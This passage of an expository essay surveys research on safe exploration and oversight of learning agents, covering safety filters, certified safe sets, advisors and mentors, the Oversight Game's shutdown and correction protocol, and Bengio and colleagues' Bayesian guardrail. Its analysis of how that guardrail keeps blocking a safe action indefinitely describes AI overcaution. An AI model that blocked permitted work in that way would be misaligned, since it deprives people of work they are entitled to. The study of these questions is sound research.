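Certified detours performed best every time, but passive learning alone achieved 81% of the improvement in the first layout and at least 95% in the others. Ordinary operation was already informative in these tasks. The weighted controller learned slightly more about the constants than the certified one but performed worse, because it kept probing after the information had stopped being useful. On the race track, it spent more than 70 seconds of each lap on informative driving, compared with 10.5 seconds for the certified method.

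The guarantee for the racing car is weaker than the drone's because no tube guarantees the car's backup plan. Instead, the planner simulates each plan 1,000 times, drawing the tire friction at random from the remaining range, and accepts the plan if a statistical upper bound on its failure rate is within a tolerance. A plan that never fails in simulation still gets a bound of 0.7%, because a plan with a true failure rate of 0.7% would pass all 1,000 simulations about 0.08% of the time, the error rate set for each test.

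Naveed and colleagues tried three tolerances on a slippery track. At 1%, the chosen plan caused no violation in eight seconds. At 5% and 10%, the chosen plans had bounds of 4.1% and 9.4%, and both broke the limit on tire forces. The true friction was 0.45, the lowest value still considered possible, but the simulations drew from the whole range between 0.45 and 0.58. Averaging over the remaining models can therefore allow a plan that is likely to fail under the true one, whereas checking the plan against every model would rule it out.

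The racing guarantee also covers only one planning round at a time. If the car planned once a second during a 76-second lap, and each plan had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 53%.

### Learning under a safety filter

Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, argue that blocking unsafe actions during training need not make the final policy worse, contrary to common belief. Their perfect filter replaces an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest set of states in which failure is always avoidable. They prove that an agent trained behind such a filter never fails, that learning algorithms converge as they would without it, and that an optimal policy learned this way performs as well as the best safe policy when run through the same filter.

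The main step of the proof is to show that the best achievable reward is the same with the filter as under the safety constraint itself. The filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so every safe policy is still available to the agent. Every other action has the effect of some safe action, so the agent can't gain anything by proposing it.

This result doesn't show that a verified safe set will grow. A perfect filter permits the whole true safe set, but an overseer who is still learning can permit only the verified set. In the earlier pump example, an agent behind a filter that allows only low and medium would learn to use medium, even though high is safe and better. The theorem also requires a filter that never changes, while certified widening changes the filter repeatedly.

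Oh and colleagues' experiments show that a good filter can be built with a simulator. They trained a simulated car to reach a goal or follow a circle without hitting walls or pillars, and learned the filter's fallback policy in simulation. One version of the filter simulated each proposed action and checked that the car could still come to a safe stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each task, and the final policies scored at least as well as those trained without a filter. Another version used a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than either unfiltered method. Oh and colleagues could build these filters because they could test unsafe actions in the simulator without harm, which an overseer limited to verified actions in the real world cannot do.

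### A wrong smoothness constant

Most of these methods need an additional constant, which *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* calls a "critical hyperparameter". The three settings in the SafeOpt example show why. Suppose the readings narrow the score of setting 3 to between 2.5 and 2.7. With L = 2, setting 4 could score as little as 0.5, so it fails the check. Even if setting 3 scored 2.7, setting 4 would be guaranteed a score of only 0.7. Setting 3 is therefore no longer an expander, and the set stops growing whether or not setting 4 is safe.

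With L = 1.5, the same readings guarantee a score of 1.0, so setting 4 passes. But if scores can really change by 2 per unit and setting 3 scores 2.6, setting 4 may score only 0.6, in which case SafeOpt has certified a harmful action.

Setting the constant L too high does less damage if actions form a continuum. Suppose a dose x scores 5 − x and the safety threshold is 0. Doses up to 5 are then safe, and the true L is 1. Starting from zero with L = 2, and ignoring noise, SafeOpt certifies doses up to 2.5, then 3.75, then about 4.4, approaching 5. With L = 4 the steps are shorter but approach the same limit. But if only whole doses are available, L = 4 stops the growth at 2, because the score of 3 there certifies only doses within 0.75 of it. On Yang and colleagues' grids, a slight overestimate could also end growth early.

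Some versions of SafeOpt don't use L. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), an action passes if its own lower bound is above the threshold, and *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that popular variants also leave L out of this step. These versions rely on the kernel for the smoothness assumption. In the Gaussian-process example, with a threshold of 0 and bounds of two standard deviations, a reading of 1.5 verifies another action only if their correlation is at least 0.8. A common kernel sets the correlation at distance d to exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is the length scale. One reading then verifies actions up to a distance of 0.67ℓ, so an engineer who doubles ℓ doubles that distance.

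The overseer cannot use readings from inside the set to confirm L or ℓ for actions outside it, and so needs other grounds for the assumption, such as the physics of the machine.

### Actions with no natural distance

The drugs in a pharmacy don't lie on a scale the way doses and voltages do. Shinde and colleagues, like most researchers in this line of work, assume a kernel that defines distances between states. An overseer could define a kernel for drugs by assigning a correlation to each pair. In the example above, a good result with one drug would verify another if the assigned correlation was 0.8 but not if it was 0.7. Someone has to choose that correlation before anyone has tried the other drug.

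Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, widen the safe set by ruling out models instead of using distance. Their agent starts with a finite list of models, each with a computer-checked proof of which actions are safe under it. It takes only actions that are safe under every remaining model and removes a model when an observation contradicts it. An active version prefers actions that would rule out a model. They tested it on a simulated cruise control whose response to commands varied by an unknown factor. Over 1,000 training episodes, the agent had no safety violations and avoided 204 more crashes than an earlier method.

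Fulton and Platzer prove that the list shrinks to the true model if, in every state, each false model can be exposed by an action that is safe under all the models. The locked-in pump fails this condition because neither low nor medium can expose the false model.

A single chance to take an informative safe action does not guarantee that an agent will identify the true model. In Fulton and Platzer's counterexample, the controller has one chance to set a value x to 0 or 1. Under the three candidate models, x then stays constant, grows at a rate of 5, or grows at a rate equal to x. If x really stays constant, setting it to 0 rules out the rate of 5, but the other two models both predict that x will remain 0, and there is no further trial. Setting x to 1 would have distinguished all three models. Both choices are safe and rule out at least one model, so an agent that accepts any such action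 may choose 0 and never identify the true model.

### Safe regions that are cut off

In the earlier dose example, harmful doses from 5 to 7 cut off the harmless ones from 7 to 9. SafeOpt's reachable set ends at 5 no matter how accurate L is, because the score falls to the threshold there and leaves no margin for another step.

If the overseer has a finite list of possible models, trials on one side of a harmful gap can show that options on the other side are safe. Suppose the overseer considers two dose curves possible. Both predict harm at doses from 5 to 7, but only one predicts that doses from 7 to 9 are harmless, and the two predict different scores at a dose of 3. Trials at 3 can then verify that doses from 7 to 9 are harmless without anyone taking a dose of 6. This requires a much stronger assumption, that one of the two curves is correct everywhere.

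GoSafe, an extension of SafeOpt that Baumann and colleagues introduced in 2021, can reach separate safe regions by interrupting trials. It tunes controllers for machines. It can start an unverified controller from a separate region while monitoring the machine's state, and a known backup controller takes over if the machine gets close to a state from which the backup could not recover. The unverified controller need not be safe on its own, because the overseer approves it only in combination with the interruption. The method needs frequent measurements, a fast switch and reliable knowledge of which states are recoverable, and its guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty. It would not work for testing a tablet, because nobody can withdraw the tablet once a patient has swallowed it.

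Results from a related task can also provide evidence about a separate region. Suppose an earlier patient took a dose of 8 and had a score of 1.5. Under the same assumptions as before, that result verifies a dose of 8 for a new patient if the two patients' scores at that dose have a correlation of at least 0.8. The doctor can compare the patients at doses up to 5, but close agreement there does not prove that they would respond alike at 8. The earlier patient also had to take a dose of 8 before it was known to be safe, so only the new patient avoids that risk.

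## The view that agents should learn without trying

Supporters of learning without trying want agents to rely on outside evidence whenever a trial could do serious harm. For example, a doctor may know how an earlier patient responded to a dose of 8, which is evidence that no cautious trial on the new patient could have produced. An agent can ask someone who knows, study records of what others have done, or run the action in a simulator. Any of these might end lock-in, since the proofs assume no outside evidence.

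Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that if a person can do a task, somebody already knows how to avoid disaster in it. This knowledge is difficult to give to a machine because much of it is intuitive and hard to specify formally, so Kosoy has a person take part in the learning.

### Handing the decision to an advisor

In each round, Kosoy's agent either acts itself or delegates to an advisor and observes what the advisor does and what happens next. Kosoy assumes that the advisor is "ε-sane", meaning that in every state it avoids all actions that permanently reduce what the agent can achieve and takes the best long-term action with probability above ε.

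The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a number of rounds, and then draws again. Before every action, it checks that the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis it has not yet discarded. If the action fails the check, the agent delegates to the advisor.

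This is the strict overseer's rule, with the operator's choices as a new source of evidence. In the earlier pump example, the high setting was safe, but trials at low and medium could never verify that. Suppose a harmful high setting would permanently wreck the pump. The agent considers two hypotheses, that high is safe and a sane operator uses it in at least 10% of rounds, or that high is harmful and a sane operator never uses it. Once the operator chooses high in a delegated round, the agent can rule out the harmful hypothesis and use high itself. If the operator has not chosen high after 50 delegated rounds, the safe hypothesis looks very unlikely, since an operator who used high 10% of the time would avoid it for that long only about 0.5% of the time.

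Kosoy measures the agent's shortfall against the best possible policy, which may be much better than the advisor's. If the agent plans over roughly H rounds, the bound on its average shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/H^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows in proportion to H^(1/4). Making the horizon 16 times as long therefore halves the bound and only doubles the number of delegations.

The constants are large, however. With N hypotheses and A actions, the bound on the shortfall includes the factor

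(N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A))^(1/4)

For the pump, with two hypotheses, three settings and ε = 0.1, this factor alone makes the bound uninformative for horizons shorter than about 580 rounds. With ten hypotheses, that threshold rises to about 30 million rounds.

### Knowing when a situation is unfamiliar

Kosoy's world has a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually get help in every one. But a doctor never sees exactly the same patient twice. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues let the agent apply a mentor's advice to similar situations.

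In each round, the agent sees a situation x and either picks an action or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, so multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through all the rounds. The agent never observes these probabilities. If π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, the assumption about similarity is

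|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

If the agent does in x what the mentor would do in x′, the risk increases by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks in a shrinking share of rounds, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so advice about one section doesn't help in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and two possible actions, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 times in a million rounds. At least 9,000 sections get no advice, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them, which leads to about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake adds 1 in 40,000 to the risk on average, so the agent's chance of getting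 through all the rounds without a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's behavior follows a pattern the agent can learn. For example, if the mentor treats every patient whose temperature is above some fixed level, the agent only has to find that level. Plaut and colleagues express this as a condition on the set of policies the mentor might be following. In one version, the set must have a finite VC dimension, meaning there is a largest number of situations for which it contains every possible combination of actions. The situations must also be reasonably spread out, so that an opponent cannot concentrate them on the hardest cases.

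The algorithm uses a standard learning routine to imitate the mentor and gets its data by occasionally asking the mentor questions at random. The agent also asks the mentor whenever it is about to take an action and the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose that action. The routine limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits how much each one adds to the risk. If a single number describes each situation and there are a million rounds, the check allows a distance of up to 0.0001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent then makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.0001 to the risk, for a total of at most about 1%.

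Unlike SafeOpt, the algorithm doesn't need to know L, although a larger L weakens the guarantee. The number of features needed to describe a situation has a much greater effect. Over a million rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantees are:

| Features | Added risk of catastrophe | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 2 | 6% | 250,000 |
| 5 | 28% | 530,000 |
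| 10 | 52% | 720,000 |

With ten features, the theorem would guarantee a risk of 1% or less only after about 10^42 rounds. This is a worst-case figure, and an agent may do far better in practice.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the method to agents that must also earn reward, in a world with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. They prove that the agent's average shortfall in reward and its rate of asking for help both go to zero. They measure the shortfall against what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so if an agent ruins its prospects early, everything it loses afterwards counts. This guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of features grows.

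### A pessimist that defers

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent can start with any countable set of world-models that includes the true one, and it needs neither a finite list of hypotheses nor a measure of similarity. It ranks the models by probability and selects from the top until their combined probability exceeds β. It then picks the policy with the best worst case across the selected models.

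The agent decides whether to defer to a mentor by drawing one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. It lets the mentor choose the action if the mentor's expected reward under that pair exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if that worst case is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of deferring goes to zero. They also limit the risk that the agent itself ever causes a given kind of event for the first time:

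probability ≤ (1 − β)/w

Here w is the initial weight of a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, this model fits the evidence exactly as well as the truth does, so the agent keeps it under consideration if β is close enough to 1. The agent's worst-case reward for any policy that causes the event is then zero, so it takes some other action or defers. Nobody has to define the event in advance, although it must be simple enough for the agent's models to detect.

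If w is one in a million, β must be 0.99999999 to keep the probability below 1%. Letting the mentor make all the decisions for an initial period can raise the weight. But the results about reward and deferring hold only in the limit, so an overseer cannot use them to predict how long the agent will need help. The agent's beliefs are also intractable to compute for a rich set of models.

### Learning when to ask

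In all these methods, the designer fixes the rule for asking. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the agent and the overseer learn it together. At each step, the agent chooses to act alone or ask, and the overseer simultaneously chooses to trust the agent or oversee it. The overseer can replace the agent's action or shut the system down only if the agent asked and the overseer chose to oversee.

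Overman and Bayati first trained an agent for 5,000 episodes to cross a 10 × 12 grid, where the quickest routes ran along dirt paths. They then put lava on the paths in three places, all of them on the trained agent's route. They left that agent unchanged and trained two more policies, one for when to ask and one for when to oversee. Both policies received the same reward, with penalties of 50 for entering lava, 0.1 for each request, 0.1 for each act of oversight and 0.05 for each step. The simulated overseer could recognize lava but did not know the goal, so it replaced the agent's action with a random one that avoided the lava.

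Within 2,500 training iterations, the violation rate fell from about 15% to zero. The rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28.2%, and the agent still reached its goal. Overman and Bayati also trained a pair of language models the same way on simulated tool-use tasks.

They prove that if any pair of policies is completely safe, then one such pair needs the least oversight, and neither side can reduce that oversight alone without giving up safety. They also prove a limit on how much the corrections can harm the original task. If each correction loses at most ε, the total discounted loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the current one. With the grid's γ of 0.99 and a loss of 0.1 per correction, the limit is 10, equal to the entire reward for reaching the goal.

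The experiment is good evidence that the two sides can learn to coordinate, but the learning was not safe. The policies learned where to ask partly by entering lava, which was harmless only because the lava was simulated. The overseer also knew from the start which moves would enter lava. An overseer who doesn't know whether a pump's high setting is harmful could not correct the agent in this way.

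### Learning from recorded successes

In some tasks the agent cannot ask for help and must not fail even once. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, give the example of tiny robots that deliver a drug inside a human body. Their method forbids trials altogether and learns from records of plans that succeeded, for instance while a human operator was in control.

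The learner needs an action model, which describes the conditions each action requires and the changes it causes. Stern and Juba's method assumes that an action requires everything that was true each time it was recorded. Suppose the only record shows a truck driving from A to B, picking up a package, driving to C and unloading. The learner assumes that the truck can drive from A to B only if the package is at B, and from B to C only if the package is on board. A second record, in which the truck makes the same trips with the package elsewhere, removes both restrictions.

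An action thus passes only if it would work under every model that fits the records, as with a verified safe set. Stern and Juba prove that every plan the learner finds will succeed. The price is that it sometimes finds no plan although one exists. To limit how often this happens, it is enough to have

(2 ln d × A/ε) × (X + log₂(2A/δ))

records, where A is the number of actions, X is the number of variables that describe a state, and d is the largest number of values a variable can take. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner then fails to find a plan for at most a fraction ε of new tasks.

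For 50 actions and 20 yes-or-no variables, with ε and δ both at 5%, the formula requires about 43,000 records. Those variables allow about a million states. Doubling the variables squares the number of states but raises the number of records needed only to about 71,000.

The guarantee assumes that the learner can observe the whole state, that actions have predictable effects, and that new tasks come from the same source as the recorded ones. The learner also cannot use actions that never appear in the records. For example, if the operator never picked up a package at A, the learner cannot plan to do so.

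*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) pairs this pessimistic model with an optimistic one, which requires only what the records prove necessary. Plans from the optimistic model may fail, but if it yields no plan, none exists. An overseer could use both models to decide where to look for more evidence. If a task has a plan only under the optimistic model, another record might allow one under the pessimistic model too.

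Aineto and Scala also use records of failures. Suppose the learner thinks picking up a package at B may require both the truck and the package to be there. If an attempt fails with the package at B and the truck at A, the learner can infer that the truck must be at B too. Aineto and Scala prove that both models converge on the true one given enough examples, though the pessimistic model often rejects valid plans before then.

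### When a simulated trial counts

In a simulator, an agent can try an action that would be disastrous in reality. But the result follows from the simulator's own model, so it cannot show that the model is right. A simulator of the pump built on the assumption that high is safe will show no harm in any number of runs. Since the opposite assumption would produce harm every time, running the simulator doesn't help the overseer decide which assumption is correct.

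Simulated trials do count if the overseer can put an upper bound on the simulator's error for the action in question. Suppose the simulated and real probabilities of failure differ by at most e. If an action never fails in 3,000 simulated runs, the overseer can be 95% confident that its simulated failure rate is below 0.1%, and therefore that its real rate is below 0.1% + e. If e is 2%, this upper bound is 2.1%, and no number of additional runs could bring it below 2%.

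Errors can also add up over a sequence of actions. If the simulator's probabilities for the outcome of each step are off by up to 0.1 percentage points, the failure probability of a 50-step plan can be off by up to 5 points. A plan that fails 1% of the time in the simulator might fail 6% of the time in reality.

To find e, the overseer has to compare the simulator with the real world, which it can do directly only for permitted actions. Extending the limit to a forbidden action requires an assumption linking that action to permitted ones, as certified widening does. For example, engineers who have checked a car simulator at low speeds can use it to judge higher speeds only if they have reason to think the same physics applies there.

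Simulation can also help when the overseer trusts its set of models but cannot work out their consequences by hand. Simulating an action may show that it is safe under every remaining model. The simulations add no evidence about the world, but they let the overseer permit actions it had excluded because nobody had done the calculation.

The most dangerous errors come from what the designers left out. In Overman and Bayati's grid, 5,000 episodes without lava gave no evidence of what the agent would do when lava appeared. Kosoy doubts that simulators can capture every relevant detail of tasks such as surgery or controlling a spacecraft. Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet situations its laboratory training did not include, and that it should recognize them as unfamiliar and ask for help.

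### Options that no mentor would try

The main objection to this approach is that a mentor can pass on only what they know or dare to do. Cohen and Hutter prove a version of this for their own agent. As β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent takes only actions the mentor might take.

Suppose the operator in the pump example avoids the high setting purely out of habit. Kosoy's agent assumes that a sane operator would sometimes use high if it were safe and best, so after 50 delegated rounds without it, the agent would conclude that high is harmful. It would be restricted to the same two settings as a locked-in agent, but it would be worse than ignorant because it would be confident in a false explanation of the operator's behavior.

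Plaut and colleagues avoid that false conclusion by comparing the agent only with its mentor, but their measure of regret then omits any loss the two share. An agent that copies an operator who always uses medium has no regret by this measure, although it loses 0.3 more per round than it would on high.

Defenders can reply that an agent may outperform its mentor using only actions the mentor sometimes takes. In an example by Cohen and Hutter, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. Kosoy's result allows much larger gains. If an advisor gets each step of a 20-step task right 10% of the time, it would complete the whole task once in 10^20 attempts. The agent can learn the steps separately and then perform all 20, so it can complete a task that nobody has ever completed. For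 complex environments, Cohen and Hutter argue informally that people very often miss patterns in their own experience that are 99% likely to be real, and that a pessimistic agent could exploit these patterns.

An overseer may also be able to approve plans they would never have thought of. The overseer in the lava experiment knew neither the goal nor the route. But the overseer must recognize danger, which can be harder than avoiding it. Cohen and Hutter warn that mentors may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one they would never have taken themselves. Their agent therefore relies on what the mentor does rather than what the mentor would approve.

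A similar problem arises when a mentor takes over partway through the agent's plan. An engineer who has never caused an accident in a familiar plant might cause one after taking charge of a half-built reactor that the agent designed. Kosoy's definition excludes this case by requiring the advisor to be safe in every state. In practice, the agent could log its reasoning for the engineer to read first, but this would help only if the engineer could understand it.

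None of these replies covers the case where nobody knows whether an action is safe and no trusted model can settle it. Someone then has to try the action, or it stays forbidden. It can still make sense for a person to try it, because the person may notice early signs of trouble that the agent would miss, and one result can serve many agents. One operator's trial of high could verify it for a thousand identical pumps, though it would wreck a pump if high turns out to be harmful.

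## The view that some ignorance should be kept

An overseer can decide that finding out whether the pump's high setting is safe isn't worth risking a wrecked pump, and forbid the setting permanently, knowing that it may be safe. Supporters of keeping some ignorance think this is often the right decision. One of their arguments rests on a theorem about what happens to an agent that leaves nothing undiscovered.

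### An agent that tries everything

Much research on agents that learn from rewards assumes that the environment is ergodic, so the agent can get from any state to any other and recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption. Their agent might be in any environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. They ask what follows if the agent is asymptotically optimal, meaning that in any of these environments it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. The strong version requires the gap between its expected future reward and the best achievable one to shrink to zero with probability 1, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time.

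Past mistakes don't count against an agent under this standard. An agent stuck at the bottom of a pit meets it, because no policy could do better from there. Regret measures that compare the agent with the best policy followed from the start are much stricter.

Even so, the standard forces the agent to keep exploring. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent has pressed a red button ten times with no benefit. Everything it has seen also fits an otherwise identical environment in which the eleventh press brings a reward of 1 in every later step. If the agent never presses again, it will miss that reward forever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal in that environment. It therefore has to press an eleventh time and, by the same argument, a twelfth. Cohen and colleagues prove a general version, the "Try Everything" lemma. If a recognizable situation keeps recurring, a strongly asymptotically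 optimal agent will carry out every computable plan of any finite length from that situation, infinitely often.

The lemma assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that brings nearly maximal rewards forever. An agent that had found one could stop exploring, since nothing better would be possible. Cohen and colleagues note that all existing asymptotically optimal agents try everything even when a heaven exists.

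Suppose that one of these plans destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time. The chance of surviving n separate attempts is then at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1%, this bound is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000, and it approaches zero as attempts continue. The agent can survive indefinitely only if it stops getting opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world can normally find some way to destroy itself. They compare it to a patient in a mental hospital, where even a pen provides the means. The result is slightly weaker for a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, whose opportunities may continue but must become rare.

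Under the theorem, any event, not only destruction, either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. This holds no matter how cleverly the agent learns, as long as it cannot rule out any computable environment in advance.

That condition also limits the theorem's relevance to oversight. An overseer who considers only two models of a pump can stop testing once the readings distinguish between them. The theorem gives no timescale, and it is not an argument against a few trials, since one attempt at a 1% risk leaves a 99% chance of survival. It is a strong reason not to aim to discover everything, but it gives little guidance about whether to try a particular action.

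Less ambitious goals avoid the result. An agent can aim to do as well as a mentor who explores on its behalf, or to be Bayes-optimal, which means maximizing expected reward given its current beliefs. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the second goal with a choice between two actions. Action A always gives a reward of ½. Action B gives a reward of 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. The agent values each step's reward at 90% of the previous step's.

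At the start, there is a 25% chance that B already gives a reward. On a scale where a reward of 1 in every step counts as 1, trying B once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if B still gives no reward at step 100, the chance that it ever will is 1 in 103. Another trial would then lower the expected value to at most 0.46, so the agent stays with A forever, even though B might start giving rewards at the next step.

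### Rothschild's seller

Economists found the same behavior in ordinary commerce. In 1974, Michael Rothschild asked whether a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price, but experiments optimally, will eventually learn the best price. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) reports that he found the answer is generally no for a seller with a finite list of prices. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (Loginova and Taylor, 2006) explains that this is because experiments have an opportunity cost.

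Suppose every customer accepts a price of 5, and the seller thinks the share who accept 10 is equally likely to be 75% or 25%. A price of 10 brings in an average of either 7.5 or 2.5 per customer. Each sale at 10 triples the odds that the share is 75%, and each refusal cuts them to a third. Sales at 5 provide no information about that share because everyone accepts, so a seller who has good reason to switch to 5 never gets a reason to switch back.

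If the seller values each customer's money at 90% of the previous customer's, the best policy is to charge 10 until refusals outnumber sales by two, then charge 5 for good. At that point there is a 10% chance that demand is high. Another attempt at 10 would lose 2 on average, and the information from it would be worth only about 0.36. But even when demand is high, there is a 1/9 chance that refusals get two ahead at some point and the ideal seller settles permanently for two thirds of the available income.

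A more patient seller, who values the next customer's money at 99% of the current customer's, keeps charging 10 until refusals outnumber purchases by four. The chance of settling on the wrong price falls to 1 in 81, but it never reaches zero as long as the seller discounts the future at all.

Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that the same thing can happen to a seller who can choose any price within a range. In an example by Harrison and colleagues, the probability of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, and such a seller could get stuck at p = 1. Both formulas give 50% there, so the seller can't learn from sales at that price which formula is correct. The best price is about 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second. A seller who stays at 1 gives up about 8% of the achievable income in the first case and 6% in the second, which may be too little to justify further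 experiments.

Experiments are worth even less if the people being tested react to them. Loginova and Taylor study a repeat buyer who may reject a high price to appear less willing to pay. They find that the seller often does best with prices that reveal nothing useful.

These results show that failing to discover a better option does not prove a mistake. But Rothschild's seller stops experimenting because the expected gain from learning is too small to justify the cost, whereas a strict overseer forbids a trial without weighing what it might gain or lose. Harrison and colleagues also give a reason not to stop too readily. They prove that two simple pricing rules keep the total expected loss below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive, if the seller values future revenue as much as present revenue and knows that one of two demand models is true. A little compulsory experimentation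 can be worthwhile when a bad trial loses only one sale.

### When waiting has a value

A wrecked pump or a cleared forest is an irreversible loss, unlike a missed sale. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) drew attention to the value of delaying an irreversible decision until more is known. Economists call this quasi-option value, or option value for short.

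The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the intergovernmental organization's guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest that could become farmland. To put numbers on the example, suppose that farming is worth 50 in each of two periods. The forest is worth 10 in the first period and either 150 or 10 in the second, with equal probability, depending on whether its species turn out to be useful. Clearing is irreversible. The expected totals are:

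| Decision | If the forest's value becomes known after the first period | If it remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Clear now | 100 | 100 |
| Preserve for both periods | 90 | 90 |
| Wait one period, then choose | 110 | 90 |

On average, clearing the forest is worth 100 and preserving it is worth 90, so a simple comparison favors clearing. But if the forest's value will become known, it is better to wait, then keep the forest if it is valuable and clear it otherwise. Waiting is worth 10 more than the best immediate decision, and this difference is the option value. The argument doesn't depend on risk aversion, since all the figures are averages.

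In the last column, waiting brings no information, so it loses its advantage. The OECD says explicitly that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. *Information and the concept of option value* gives a more general limit. When the choice is between full development and none, option value cannot exceed the value of the information in the decision.

The last column shows lock-in. An overseer who keeps the pump at low and medium while "waiting for more evidence" about high will get none from the pump. The overseer can still choose high later, but that decision will be no better than one made today. Refusing high may still be right because the possible harm is too great, but not because running the pump at low and medium will settle the question.

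Even when the agent is locked in, waiting still has value if evidence might come from outside, for example from another operator's trial or a better simulator. An overseer who relies on this argument should be able to name the expected source and say roughly when the evidence will arrive. If the only source is the irreversible action itself, as when clearing part of a forest is the only way to learn what the soil is worth, waiting delays the information along with the harm.

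The size of option value also varies greatly. A study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, cited by the OECD, found that option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than other questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. Corrigan and colleagues surveyed 158 people about improving an Iowa lake, and the implied cost of giving up a further year of learning was more than 75% of what respondents would pay for the improvement.

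### A guardrail that heeds cautious theories

Bengio and colleagues' Bayesian guardrail turns the preference for caution into a rule with an adjustable setting. In their committee example, the chair follows the member who predicts the most harm. But with thousands of members, each representing a theory, some member will predict disaster for almost anything, so the chair needs a rule for excluding the least plausible theories.

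The guardrail ranks the theories by their probability given the data. It keeps a theory if that probability is at least α times the combined probability of the theory and all those ranked above it. It then blocks an action if any of the remaining theories puts the probability of harm above a threshold. Here is an invented example for one action:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Share of the running total | Predicted chance of harm |
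|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 30% | 0.33 | 1% |
| 3 | 8% | 0.08 | 5% |
| 4 | 2% | 0.02 | 60% |

With α = 0.1, only the first two theories count, and the guardrail estimates the risk at 1%. With α = 0.05 the estimate is 5%, and with α = 0.01 it is 60%. The average prediction, weighted by probability, is 2%. If the threshold is 10%, the guardrail blocks the action only with α = 0.01.

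The guarantee holds because, although unlucky data can lower the true theory's probability, the chance that this probability ever falls below δ times its initial value is at most δ. So if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's initial probability, the guardrail keeps the true theory at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as the guardrail keeps the true theory, its estimate is never below the true risk. The guarantee holds even when the agent's choices determine what data it gets, provided the true theory was among the candidates from the beginning.

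This guarantee requires a very small α. Bengio and colleagues' ten-action bandit experiment with explosions had 1,024 possible reward patterns, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee would need α below about 0.00005. Low values of α caused the excessive blocking described earlier. At values near 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything, and it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions.

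The threshold also matters. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed frequent explosions when its threshold was a 10% risk per action. An agent that took that risk 25 times would have a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

In this experiment, each trial also provided evidence about other actions, so an agent that was allowed to act could gradually discredit the wrong theories, but an agent under lock-in cannot. Suppose the true theory starts with a probability of 1% and a rival starts at 0.01%. The rival makes the same predictions about every permitted action but predicts disaster for a forbidden one that is in fact safe. No permitted action changes the ratio between the two probabilities, so once the data have eliminated every other theory, the rival has a probability of about 1%.

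For a 95% guarantee, α must be below 0.0005, so the rival blocks the safe action forever. Even a rival with a starting probability of 1 in 200,000 could do the same. If the overseer raised α to 0.02, the guardrail would eventually permit the action, but without any new evidence about it, and the overseer would have given up the 95% guarantee. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior might limit this overcaution.

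### The cost nobody sees

As a child, one of the three researchers who proved the theorem about curiosity wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it troubled him that he might be "constantly incurring a huge opportunity cost" without ever finding out.

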